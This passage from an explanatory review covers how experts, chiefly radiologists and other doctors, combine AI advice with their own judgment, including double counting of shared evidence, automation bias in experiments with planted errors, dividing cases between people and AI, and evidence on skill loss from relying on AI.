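log(final odds) = *d* × log(own odds) + *b* × log(AI's factor).

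Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The "AI's factor" is the number by which the AI's opinion multiplies the odds. A radiologist who combines the evidence correctly has *b* = *d* = 1 and uses the factor that allows for what she has already seen, which is 5/3 in the example. If *b* is smaller than *d*, she gives the AI too little weight relative to her own reading, which is automation neglect. If she uses 4 instead of 5/3, she neglects the dependence between the two opinions, and she can make both mistakes at once.

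To estimate the weights, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from a radiologist's unaided estimates and the AI's predictions. They then compared how far each AI prediction should have moved the radiologist, according to this model, with how far it did. In the version that fit best, radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent evidence, with *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88. With *b* = 0.26, AI odds of 4 to 1 count as only about 1.4 to 1.

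This analysis assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything her reading has in common with the AI's. If they don't, the researchers misjudged how much new information the AI gave her. They also did not preregister this part of the analysis.

### Why double counting is the dangerous mistake

If an expert's only mistake is to give the AI too little weight, its advice can't make her decisions worse on average. In the shared shadow example, the correct odds rise from 3 to 1 to 5 to 1. If she gives the AI half the correct weight, her odds rise only to about 3.9 to 1. Whatever odds she requires before ordering a treatment, if the advice takes her past them, the correct calculation would have too. She may miss some of the benefit, but she changes a decision only when she should.

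The proof requires her to still give her own reading full weight (*d* = 1). Otherwise, seeing the advice could make her abandon a sound judgment. The radiologists' *d* of 0.88 is close enough to 1 that the difference probably matters little.

Double counting, by contrast, can make the radiologist's decision worse than it would have been without the AI. Suppose she orders an invasive test only if the odds are above 9 to 1. The odds are 3 to 1 on her own judgment and 5 to 1 when she correctly adds the AI's advice, so she shouldn't order the test in either case. But if she counts the shadow twice, she reaches 12 to 1 and orders it.

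Even an exact copy of her own opinion can make her worse. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a formula for cases where an expert estimates a number, such as the size of a tumor. Let *p* be the precision of what she knew beforehand, *h* the precision of her own reading and *a* that of the AI's, where precision means one divided by the variance. Let *T* be their sum, and *λ* the share of the AI's information that she already has. If she treats all of it as new, her average squared error is

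1/*T* + 2*λa*/*T*².

With *p* = 1 and *h* = *a* = 4, her error is 0.11 if the AI's information doesn't overlap with hers and 0.21 if it overlaps completely. Without the AI, her error would be 1/5, or 0.20. Complete overlap makes it slightly worse because the AI's advice only repeats her own reading, so she trusts that reading too much.

With the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, however, a radiologist in the pneumonia example would arrive at odds of about 3.8 to 1, below the correct 5 to 1. She gives the AI so little weight that double counting doesn't push her estimate too high. The harm in the experiment came partly from cases where treating the AI as independent evidence moved an estimate in the wrong direction.

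The specialists found the two main abnormalities in about 15 percent of readings. An AI prediction of 30 percent is twice that, so on its own it is evidence that something is wrong. But if a radiologist has already noticed a hazy patch, and patches like it usually lead the AI to predict 60 percent, then a prediction of 30 percent should reassure her. If she forgets that the AI's prediction already reflects the patch, she will become more worried instead. On average, the radiologists raised their estimates when the AI's prediction was between 20 and 60 percent, although they should have lowered them.

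Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings by what would happen to a radiologist's error if she treated the AI's prediction as fully independent evidence. Error is the gap between the probability she assigns and the specialists' verdict.

| Direction in which her estimate would move | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
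| Right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The gains and losses almost cancel out. The model predicts that the radiologists would have improved in all three groups if their only mistake had been to underweight the AI. They did not, which is good evidence that they also neglected the overlap.

### Why no simple rule is safe

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, proved that no rule for avoiding these problems, such as "go with whoever is more confident," is guaranteed to work, even if everyone's confidence exactly matches how often they are right.

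The theorem concerns accuracy, the share of yes-or-no questions answered correctly. Every party is *calibrated*, so when they give yes a 70 percent probability, the answer is yes 70 percent of the time. A *collaboration strategy* is a fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or a no. It is *reliable* if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate party in every possible setting. The theorem states that every reliable strategy always follows the same party, whatever the others think, except when another party is completely certain, at 0 or 100 percent, or when the chosen party is at exactly 50 percent. In the 50 percent case, the rule must have one fixed answer.

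Here is a small example with 100 patients at each of two invented hospitals:

| Doctor's estimate | AI's estimate | Patients | Ill at hospital A | Ill at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 45 | 45 | 40 |
| 90% | 40% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 40% | 90% | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 40% | 40% | 45 | 20 | 15 |

The doctor and the AI are calibrated at both hospitals. At hospital A, for instance, the doctor gives 50 patients a 90 percent chance of being ill, and 45 of them are. Working alone, the doctor and the AI each judge 75 patients correctly at either hospital.

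When the doctor and the AI disagree, the one who says 90 percent is more confident, so the rule is to call the patient ill. Averaging their estimates gives 65 percent and the same answer. This rule is correct for only 70 patients at hospital A, fewer than the doctor or the AI alone, and for 80 at hospital B. The opposite rule, calling these patients healthy, is correct for 80 at A and 70 at B. The estimates alone don't show which hospital one is in.

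Hospital A could check its records of past disagreements to learn whether the doctor or the AI tends to be right when they disagree, and then it could safely beat both. The theorem shows that knowing how confident each one is isn't enough without this information. It doesn't rule out people and AI doing better together. Guarantees are also possible if their errors are independent, or if the goal is an accurate probability. For example, averaging their probabilities never gives a larger expected squared error than the worse party's.

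Peng and colleagues see one safe way to collaborate without such records, which is to let one party decide every case except those where the other is certain. Being 95 percent sure isn't enough, because a party that sure may be right less than 95 percent of the time when the other disagrees.

### Sending each case to a person or to the AI

Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing X-rays between radiologists and AI, and rarely having both judge the same one. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its predictions help radiologists, but the AI alone does better, and radiologists who see its prediction are no faster. When the AI is uncertain, radiologists do better than the AI, but seeing its prediction makes them worse. The first kind of case should therefore go to the AI and the second to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction.

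The best way to divide cases between radiologists and AI depends on the cost of a missed finding. For cloudy areas in the lungs, if each human reading costs $10, the AI should take almost every case when a miss costs less than $100. As the cost of a miss rises, radiologists should take part in up to 51 percent of cases, mostly without AI. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they would never need to work without AI, and at $10,000 per miss, the AI would take 21 percent of cases alone and radiologists would take the rest with AI.

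These figures come from calculations on the experiment's data, not from a trial of the new system. The calculations treat one finding at a time, although an X-ray may show several. Radiologists might also read cases differently if they know they get only the ones the AI found uncertain.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such a division, though with members of the public instead of experts. About 2,000 people judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. The AI, GPT-4o, gave them a probability but no reasons. In the divided conditions, it decided alone when its probability was below roughly a third or above roughly two-thirds.

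| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% |
| People who saw the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| Divided, with people not seeing the AI's probability | 74.7% |
| Divided, with people seeing it | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI worked better than leaving all of them to the AI. Showing people the AI's probability for their share added only 0.2 points, which could be chance. A small gain makes sense, because people got the statements where that probability was not very informative.

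These participants underused the AI because they overvalued their own judgment, whereas the radiologists valued their own reading about correctly but distrusted the AI. Under the same kind of model, the participants gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.8, which is close to correct, and their own judgment a weight of 1.6, which is too high. Amateurs may therefore mainly need to learn how often they are wrong, while radiologists may mainly need to learn how often the AI is right. The experiment can't confirm that people double count, because the participants' judgments overlapped very little with the AI's.

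### Making the advice useful again

In an interview with MIT IDE, Moehring suggests two ways to make AI assistance worthwhile. One is to train people to combine probabilities, perhaps with tools that direct them to the right information. The other is to train the AI to focus on what the person isn't already looking at, even if that makes it less accurate on its own. For instance, an AI for radiologists might specialize in the findings they most often miss.

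Persuading experts to trust AI more could make their judgments worse if they still double count. In the pneumonia example, giving the AI full weight while double counting would move the radiologist's odds from about 3.8 to 1 to about 10.5 to 1, much further from the correct 5 to 1. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, using a mathematical model in which too little trust can partly compensate for double counting.

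In their model, a more capable AI can make such a person less accurate. If she gives the AI a weight of *β* and already has a share *λ* of its evidence, this can happen when *λ* is greater than 1 − *β*/2. The overlap must exceed half if she fully trusts the AI (*β* = 1), and 86 percent if she gives it a weight of about 0.28.

Experience changes how much weight radiologists give an AI. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 of them as a hospital system introduced a tool for detecting blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged, but by the second year they rejected only 12 percent. Patient mortality didn't change. The radiologists may have learned when the tool was reliable, or just stopped questioning its findings, and the rejection rate can't show which.

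### From image classifiers to models that give reasons

A radiologist who gets only a probability from CheXpert can't tell whether it reflects the shadow she noticed or something she overlooked. A language model can list the details behind its answer. If the list includes only the shadow, she knows to discount the model's opinion, and if it includes the patient's recent trip, which she forgot to consider, she has new information. Seeing reasons could therefore help her avoid counting the same evidence twice, but it could also make double counting worse if a persuasive paragraph about the same shadow feels like additional evidence. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their advice to have people and AI work separately applies to generative AI.

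The finding that AI advice doesn't help on average doesn't hold for every newer model. In most of the trials with language models, doctors who used AI improved. CheXpert was only moderately better than the radiologists and worked from the same image they did. An expert can gain a lot from an AI that is far more accurate than she is, even if she gives its advice much too little weight.

Underweighting seems to persist with language models. Kong and colleagues analyzed 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8b. AI help raised their accuracy by 21 points, but they gave its information only about a quarter of the correct weight, much like the radiologists. The correct weight would have added another 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. The kidney specialists who used GPT-5 also left more than half of their correctable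 errors uncorrected. Whether people double count a language model's advice is much less clear, because Kong and colleagues' data had too little overlap to measure it well.

Better models also leave fewer cases where people can help. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* projects what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o as the fact-checker. The share of statements worth sending to people would fall from 45.5 to 13.9 percent, and the benefit of involving them would fall from 2.3 points to 0.4. The projection assumes people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one. It also applies to amateurs, and professional fact-checkers might still improve on the AI more often.

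## Do experts notice when the AI is wrong?

An expert who reviews an AI's work can improve it only if she notices its errors. In experiments that planted errors in the AI's advice, doctors followed many of the errors, even after years of practice or a course on how to evaluate AI. Errors were far more common in these experiments than in practice, so the results exaggerate how much automation bias lowers a doctor's average accuracy. But they may underestimate how hard it is to notice an error that occurs once in a hundred cases.

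### Watching a machine that usually works

Engineers faced this problem decades ago in process plants and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes what happens when a computer runs a plant and the operators only watch for faults. Experiments on attention had found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm stops working, and operators pay little attention to equipment that has run well for a long time. Making them write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without taking them in.

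Operators may also be unable to judge what they see. A company installs a computer because it does the job better than they do, then asks them to check its work. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and faster, the operators can't retrace its decisions in time. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and the company may have bought the computer because human judgment wasn't good enough for those decisions. Bainbridge concludes that the person monitoring the computer has "an impossible task."

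Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a tank leaks slowly, for example, a controller that keeps topping it up will hold the level steady until the leak is too big to offset. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Language models often don't fail obviously, because a wrong diagnosis can read as fluently as a right one.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments that followed. They found that people neglect to monitor an automatic system mostly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that simple practice doesn't cure this. Automation bias leads people to act on wrong advice (*errors of commission*) and to overlook problems because the system didn't flag them (*errors of omission*). Both experts and novices made these errors, as did teams, and training and instructions did not prevent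 them.

### Planted errors in medical advice

The best-known medical experiment predates the use of language models in clinics. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images used to guide follow-up. The radiologists saw ratings that they believed came from an AI but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40 ratings, 12 were wrong.

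| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in practice, followed the AI's wrong suggestions less often than their colleagues did, but they still misread most of the scans where the AI was wrong. Dratsch called this surprising in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (RSNA, 2023).

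The gap between the last two columns overstates the harm done by the wrong suggestions. As Diagnostic Imaging points out, the radiologists never rated the scans without AI. They would have misjudged some scans anyway, and the correct suggestions probably raised their scores. If the very experienced group would have scored 70 percent unaided, for example, the wrong suggestions lowered its score by about 25 points, not 37.

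*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compares nine readers' assessments of 20 brain scans with and without AI. The AI sometimes marked a harmless variation in a blood vessel as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with these false alarms as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group was tiny, but the effect shrank with experience, as it did in the mammogram experiment.

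Experience may protect experts less when the AI misses a cancer than when it raises a false alarm, which at least gives them a spot to examine and reject. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. With AI, they also looked at these cancers less often and for less time, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*.

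Training in the weaknesses of language models hasn't solved the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al.) describes a randomized trial, run in the summer of 2025, with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

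Physicians who received flawed recommendations in three of six cases scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those who received only correct ones. They put the right diagnosis first in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14 and 18 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, so if the three correct recommendations worked equally well in both groups, the loss on the three flawed cases was about twice as large. Only about 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and the rest can't have followed its advice. But because the comparison group had correct advice, the differences combine the harm of being misled with the loss of help that correct advice would have given.

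### Doctors who could see the outcomes

A doctor who reads a single wrong recommendation may have no way to know that it is wrong. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) let doctors compare an AI's labels with patient outcomes. In two experiments, with 105 and 118 physicians, each doctor treated 60 fictitious patients who had an invented disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half barely sensitive. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, the doctor rated how well the drug worked for each group, from 0 to 100.

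The labels meant nothing. In the first experiment the drug helped both groups equally, and in the second it helped neither.

| | Experiment 1, "high" | Experiment 1, "low" | Experiment 2, "high" | Experiment 2, "low" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without it | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| True effect of the drug | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Patients who got the drug | 89% | 56% | 78% | 37% |
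| Effect as doctors judged it | 69.5 | 51.0 | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The doctors gave the drug more often to patients with the "high" label and judged that it worked better for them. The 51.0 rating looks accurate, but doctors in the second experiment gave nearly the same rating to a drug that did nothing. Doctors in both experiments may have judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered, which was 70 percent each time, and paid little attention to the untreated ones. Following the labels also left them with less evidence. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 "high" patients, so they saw how only three fared without the drug.

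Some of this deference was reasonable. Each doctor had only 60 patients, with about 27 treated in one group and 17 in the other. With groups that small, recovery rates would differ by ten points or more roughly half the time by chance, so one doctor's patients were weak evidence against the labels. Vinas and colleagues also did not tell the doctors whether anyone had tested the AI, and they accept that deferring to it may be sensible when a disease is unfamiliar. The belief that a useless drug worked is harder to excuse, but it may have little to do with AI, since people often credit a treatment when most patients would have recovered without it.

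The participants came from an online survey platform and said they were doctors, a claim the researchers could only partly check. An earlier version of the experiment found the same pattern among ordinary internet users, though it didn't explicitly attribute the labels to an AI. *Augmentation or erosion* cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The weakness seems to be in how people take advice, so it probably won't disappear as doctors get used to AI.

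### What makes an error easier to catch

Seniority helps in reading images, where an experienced doctor has seen thousands of harmless vessels that look like aneurysms. Whether it helps elsewhere is less clear. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that experienced clinicians may gain less from AI, but the results were inconsistent. The physicians in the first drug experiment had an average of 13 years of experience, but the disease was invented, so they had no experience with it.

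Confidence doesn't seem to protect experts much from wrong advice. When the radiologists who used CheXpert were already confident that a finding was absent, its advice made them less accurate. In the first drug experiment, doctors who rated the AI as more reliable were not detectably more likely to follow its labels.

None of these experiments varied the time limit, so they can't show how many more errors doctors would catch with more time. The physicians in Pakistan had more than 12 minutes per case and their usual references, which should have been enough to check a doubtful recommendation. Time probably matters more in a busy clinic, where doctors have other tasks to attend to.

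The difficulty of checking may matter more than any of these. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review on medical education, people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. A radiologist can recheck a circled spot in seconds, but a doctor checking a language model's three-paragraph argument for a diagnosis has to work through much of the reasoning.

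A fluent explanation doesn't necessarily help experts notice the AI's errors. Jackson and colleagues found that when an AI gives reasons, people can trust its recommendations more, including the wrong ones. Many explanations are approximations that a separate method produces after the AI has made its prediction, and *Augmentation or erosion* notes that different methods can explain the same prediction in contradictory ways. Even if a doctor finds such an explanation convincing, it is little evidence that the prediction is right.

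### How planted errors distort the estimates

The suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong on 30 percent of the test scans, and half of the recommendations in the flawed group of the Pakistani trial contained errors. Few hospitals would keep a system that was wrong this often, so the table uses the mammogram readers' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions to estimate results for AIs with lower error rates. It shows how many percentage points of accuracy each group of readers would lose compared with using an AI that was never wrong.

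| AI wrong on | Inexperienced readers lose | Very experienced readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of scans | 18.0 | 11.0 |
| 10% of scans | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 2% of scans | 1.2 | 0.7 |

The lower rows assume that readers catch the same share of errors when errors are rare. Bainbridge's argument suggests they would catch a smaller share, because they would stop looking. Even so, if the AI were wrong on 2 percent of scans and the very experienced readers missed every error, they would lose only 1.6 points.

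When people rely on experts to catch an AI's errors, the share of errors the experts catch matters more than their average accuracy. Errors are rarer in practice than in studies, which probably lowers that share, but other differences could raise it. Doctors may be more careful with real patients than with a test set, and errors planted by researchers may be more plausible than real ones, and so harder to catch. Planted errors could also be less plausible, since real errors tend to occur in difficult cases, where the doctor is likely to be unsure too.

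Studies of real errors have more mixed results. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, from heart tracings. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases and rejected it in the rest, perhaps because a doctor can check a tracing quickly. Ten percent of cases led to unnecessary drugs for heart rhythm or blood clotting. In the dermatology experiment with CORA, doctors who already had the right answer mostly kept it when CORA was wrong. But their own answers were often wrong too, so they kept a right answer on only about a third of CORA's errors.

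*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which a classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who didn't. The paper calls this compelling evidence against direct adoption of the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also be hard to distinguish if those assessments had mostly matched what the doctors would have written anyway, and the result doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors the doctors caught.

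Anyone who sees one patient at a time will miss some AI errors. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion* reports that an independent evaluation of 38,455 hospital stays found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 percent of its alerts were false. A doctor might well notice the false alerts, but when the model gives no alert for a patient who turns out to have sepsis, she can't tell from that case whether such failures are rare or usual.

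### What the remedies achieve, and what they cost

The simplest remedy is for experts to judge the case before they see the AI's answer, but the evidence for it is weak. In the "teammate" trial, doctors who answered first did no better than those who saw the AI's assessment first, and the dermatology doctors answered first but still abandoned some of their correct answers. Judging first also uses up most of the time that AI might have saved. Its clearest benefit is a record of disagreements, which a hospital can use to learn whose answer to trust.

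Another proposal is to require experts to give reasons for their decisions. *Augmentation or erosion* endorses a recommendation that doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI's advice without relying on the fact that the AI gave it, and should record that justification. Dratsch suggests that people who feel accountable for their decisions are less prone to automation bias. None of the experiments above tested such a requirement, and experts could come to fill in the form without thinking, as Bainbridge's operators copied down numbers without noticing them. Half a minute of typing for each of 100 scans would also add 50 minutes to a radiologist's day. If only rejections need a written reason, the rule may increase automation bias, because accepting the advice becomes quicker.

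Dratsch also proposes showing how confident the AI is, but this has had the opposite of the intended effect. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) describes ten experiments in which people checked the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences with different kinds of AI help. They relied too much on the AI when it gave them a verdict and a confidence score, but not when it gave them only search results and selected passages of evidence. This result may not carry over to doctors diagnosing patients, but CheXpert's probabilities didn't make radiologists more accurate on average either.

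Showing evidence instead of a verdict looks like the most promising of these remedies, but evidence takes longer to read, and the expert may draw the wrong conclusion from it when the AI would have given her the right one. Evidence can also mislead, as CORA's citations sometimes did, so a source helps only if the doctor reads it closely enough to see what it supports.

The effect of training is still unknown. Everyone in the Pakistani trial had taken the course, so the trial shows that 20 hours of training didn't prevent the problem, but untrained physicians might have done worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they have had such training, but that could happen if training only made them better at using correct advice. A trial could separate this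 effect from any improvement in noticing errors by randomly assigning doctors to training and then giving all of them a mixture of right and wrong recommendations.

With a good AI, planting occasional errors in everyday work to keep people alert could easily do more harm than good. Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to raise a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. She cites a study in which people did worse with a computer's help because they made every decision themselves anyway, and checking the computer added to their work. Suppose an AI is wrong on 2 percent of cases, and planted errors make a doctor catch half of its real errors instead of a quarter. She then corrects five more errors in every thousand cases. But if she also starts to replace one more correct answer in every hundred with a wrong one, she adds about ten errors.

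Developers can also change which errors the AI makes. AuntMinnie's account of the eye-tracking study recommends lowering the AI's threshold so that it misses fewer cancers. For a given AI, this also causes more false alarms, and the aneurysm experiment suggests inexperienced readers would believe many of them. Very experienced readers would probably handle the extra alarms better, so the best threshold may depend on who reads the scans.

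To find failures that no single doctor can see, somebody has to compare the AI's output with what happened to many patients. *Augmentation or erosion* proposes tracking how often doctors override an AI, but that wouldn't have been enough with the sepsis model, because doctors can't override an alert they never received. A hospital would have had to start with the patients who developed sepsis and look up what the model had predicted for them. The hospital would have expected to find that the model had missed about 67 of the first hundred.

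## Does skill fade when experts rely on AI?

Experts who get used to AI may do worse than before when they have to work without it, but the evidence is mixed. One observational study found that experienced doctors did worse without AI after they had started using it, but a randomized trial found that experienced lawyers did better. The evidence is stronger that people learn less when an AI does a new task for them.

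An expert may score low without AI for several reasons. She may have lost the skill, she may still have it but try less hard without AI, or she may have started using AI before she learned to do the task herself. To tell these apart, researchers need her score from before she used AI, and they need to test her when she has a strong reason to try. If her score recovers as soon as the result matters to her, she hadn't lost the skill. Researchers also need experts who agree to work without AI, and many of METR's developers didn't.

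### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from four centers in Poland, where Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centers introduced an AI program that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, whether the doctor had AI depended on the date of the examination.

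Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, summarizes the comparison of 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the program began. GI & Hepatology News also reports the figure for colonoscopies done with AI.

| | Colonoscopies | Doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterward, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
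| Afterward, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The fall of 6.0 points in detection without AI has a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the table also shows that the centers did 1,382 colonoscopies in the three months after they introduced AI, compared with 795 in the three months before. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, which would explain the fall without any loss of skill. It would also explain why detection with AI was below the original rate. Zhou points out that the study didn't report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which can greatly affect how many adenomas they find.

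The patients also changed, with the share of women falling from 62 to 55 percent. Men have more adenomas, so this change should have raised detection. After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower. The adjustment couldn't account for differences nobody recorded, and Zhou couldn't tell whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned.

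Another gastroenterologist, Rajiv Bhuta, told GI & Hepatology News that his own detection rate could vary by 8 points or more by chance in so small a sample. That is a good reason not to draw conclusions about any one doctor, since each did only about 76 of these colonoscopies on average, but it is a weaker objection to the combined result.

In UCSF's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, Shazia Siddique concludes that the best performers declined the most. Detection rates fell further at centers that started with higher rates, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, and there were only four centers.

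Doctors found about as many advanced adenomas as before, and slightly more cancers (eight versus six). Siddique suggests that large growths are easier to see. The study was far too small to show whether missed adenomas harmed anyone, and it didn't count serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can be hard to spot.

Replying to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori called it hypothesis-generating and asked for rigorous trials. They also said that if using AI weakens doctors' unaided work, trials that compare the same doctors with and without AI will exaggerate its benefit. In Poland, the detection rate with AI was about three points higher than the unaided rate after AI arrived, but about three points lower than the unaided rate before then. Either difference could be due to chance. Zhou replies that one would need to know whether the doctors in the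 other trials had already been using AI.

Nobody seems to have replicated the Polish result yet, and Mori said in June 2026 that more studies were needed to confirm it (Lenharo, *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 2026). By contrast, in a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, detection without AI kept improving, particularly among high-performing doctors, according to *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the study. However, doctors found significantly more large adenomas and cancers in the colonoscopies without AI, so AI may have drawn their attention to tiny growths. This study was also observational.

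### Forgetting or trying less hard

Three months is a short time to forget a skill practiced on more than 2,000 patients. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI can leave doctors "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it, which describes reduced effort more than lost skill. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer another interpretation, skill reallocation, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. A doctor whose AI reliably spots growths may practice spotting them less and focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. Nobody has tested whether the Polish doctors' detection would have recovered if they had known about the drop.

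Short experiments can show people giving up, though this evidence doesn't come from experts. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments on fractions and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which disappeared without warning before the last three problems. Participants could skip any problem.

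| Last three problems, without AI | Solved | Skipped |
|---|---|---|
| Fractions, had used AI | 71% | 10% |
| Fractions, never had AI | 77% | 7% |
| Reading, had used AI | 76% | 8% |
| Reading, never had AI | 89% | 1% |

The table leaves out the first fractions experiment, which had a larger gap but may have excluded more weak participants from the group without AI. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping could be due to chance.

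Giving up can explain at most about half of the gap, because the rest would remain even if people who had used AI would have solved every extra problem they skipped. The rest may come partly from careless answers and partly from missed practice, since the people without AI had just worked through up to 11 similar problems on their own. Forgetting is an unlikely cause, because few people forget how to multiply fractions in 15 minutes. Participants in the fractions experiments earned nothing extra for right answers, so doctors with real patients may be less likely to give up.

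### Learning something new with AI

Even experienced professionals are beginners at some things. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two tasks that required Trio, a software library none of them had used. More than half had at least seven years' coding experience. A randomly chosen half of the group could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. All 52 then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

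Anthropic reports average scores of 50 percent for programmers who had used AI and 67 percent for those who hadn't. The AI group scored lower on average at every level of experience. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, probably because the programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them themselves. The AI group didn't finish significantly faster.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group by how they had used it:

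| Use of the AI | People | Minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |

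These groups are tiny, and the 86 percent figure comes from two people. Still, programmers who used AI to understand the task did about as well on average as those without AI, while those who let AI do the work did much worse.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that access to AI helped people learn. They gave 211 students at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. A randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT or other AI tools. On a test without AI straight afterward, this group scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3 percent. A week later the AI group was 3.9 points ahead, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, and also wrote better essays without AI.

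Some of the immediate gain may have come from cheating, which was more common in the AI group, but nobody broke the rules in the second session. The gains were mostly in the middle of the score range, so the experiment provides little evidence that AI helped the best students learn more.

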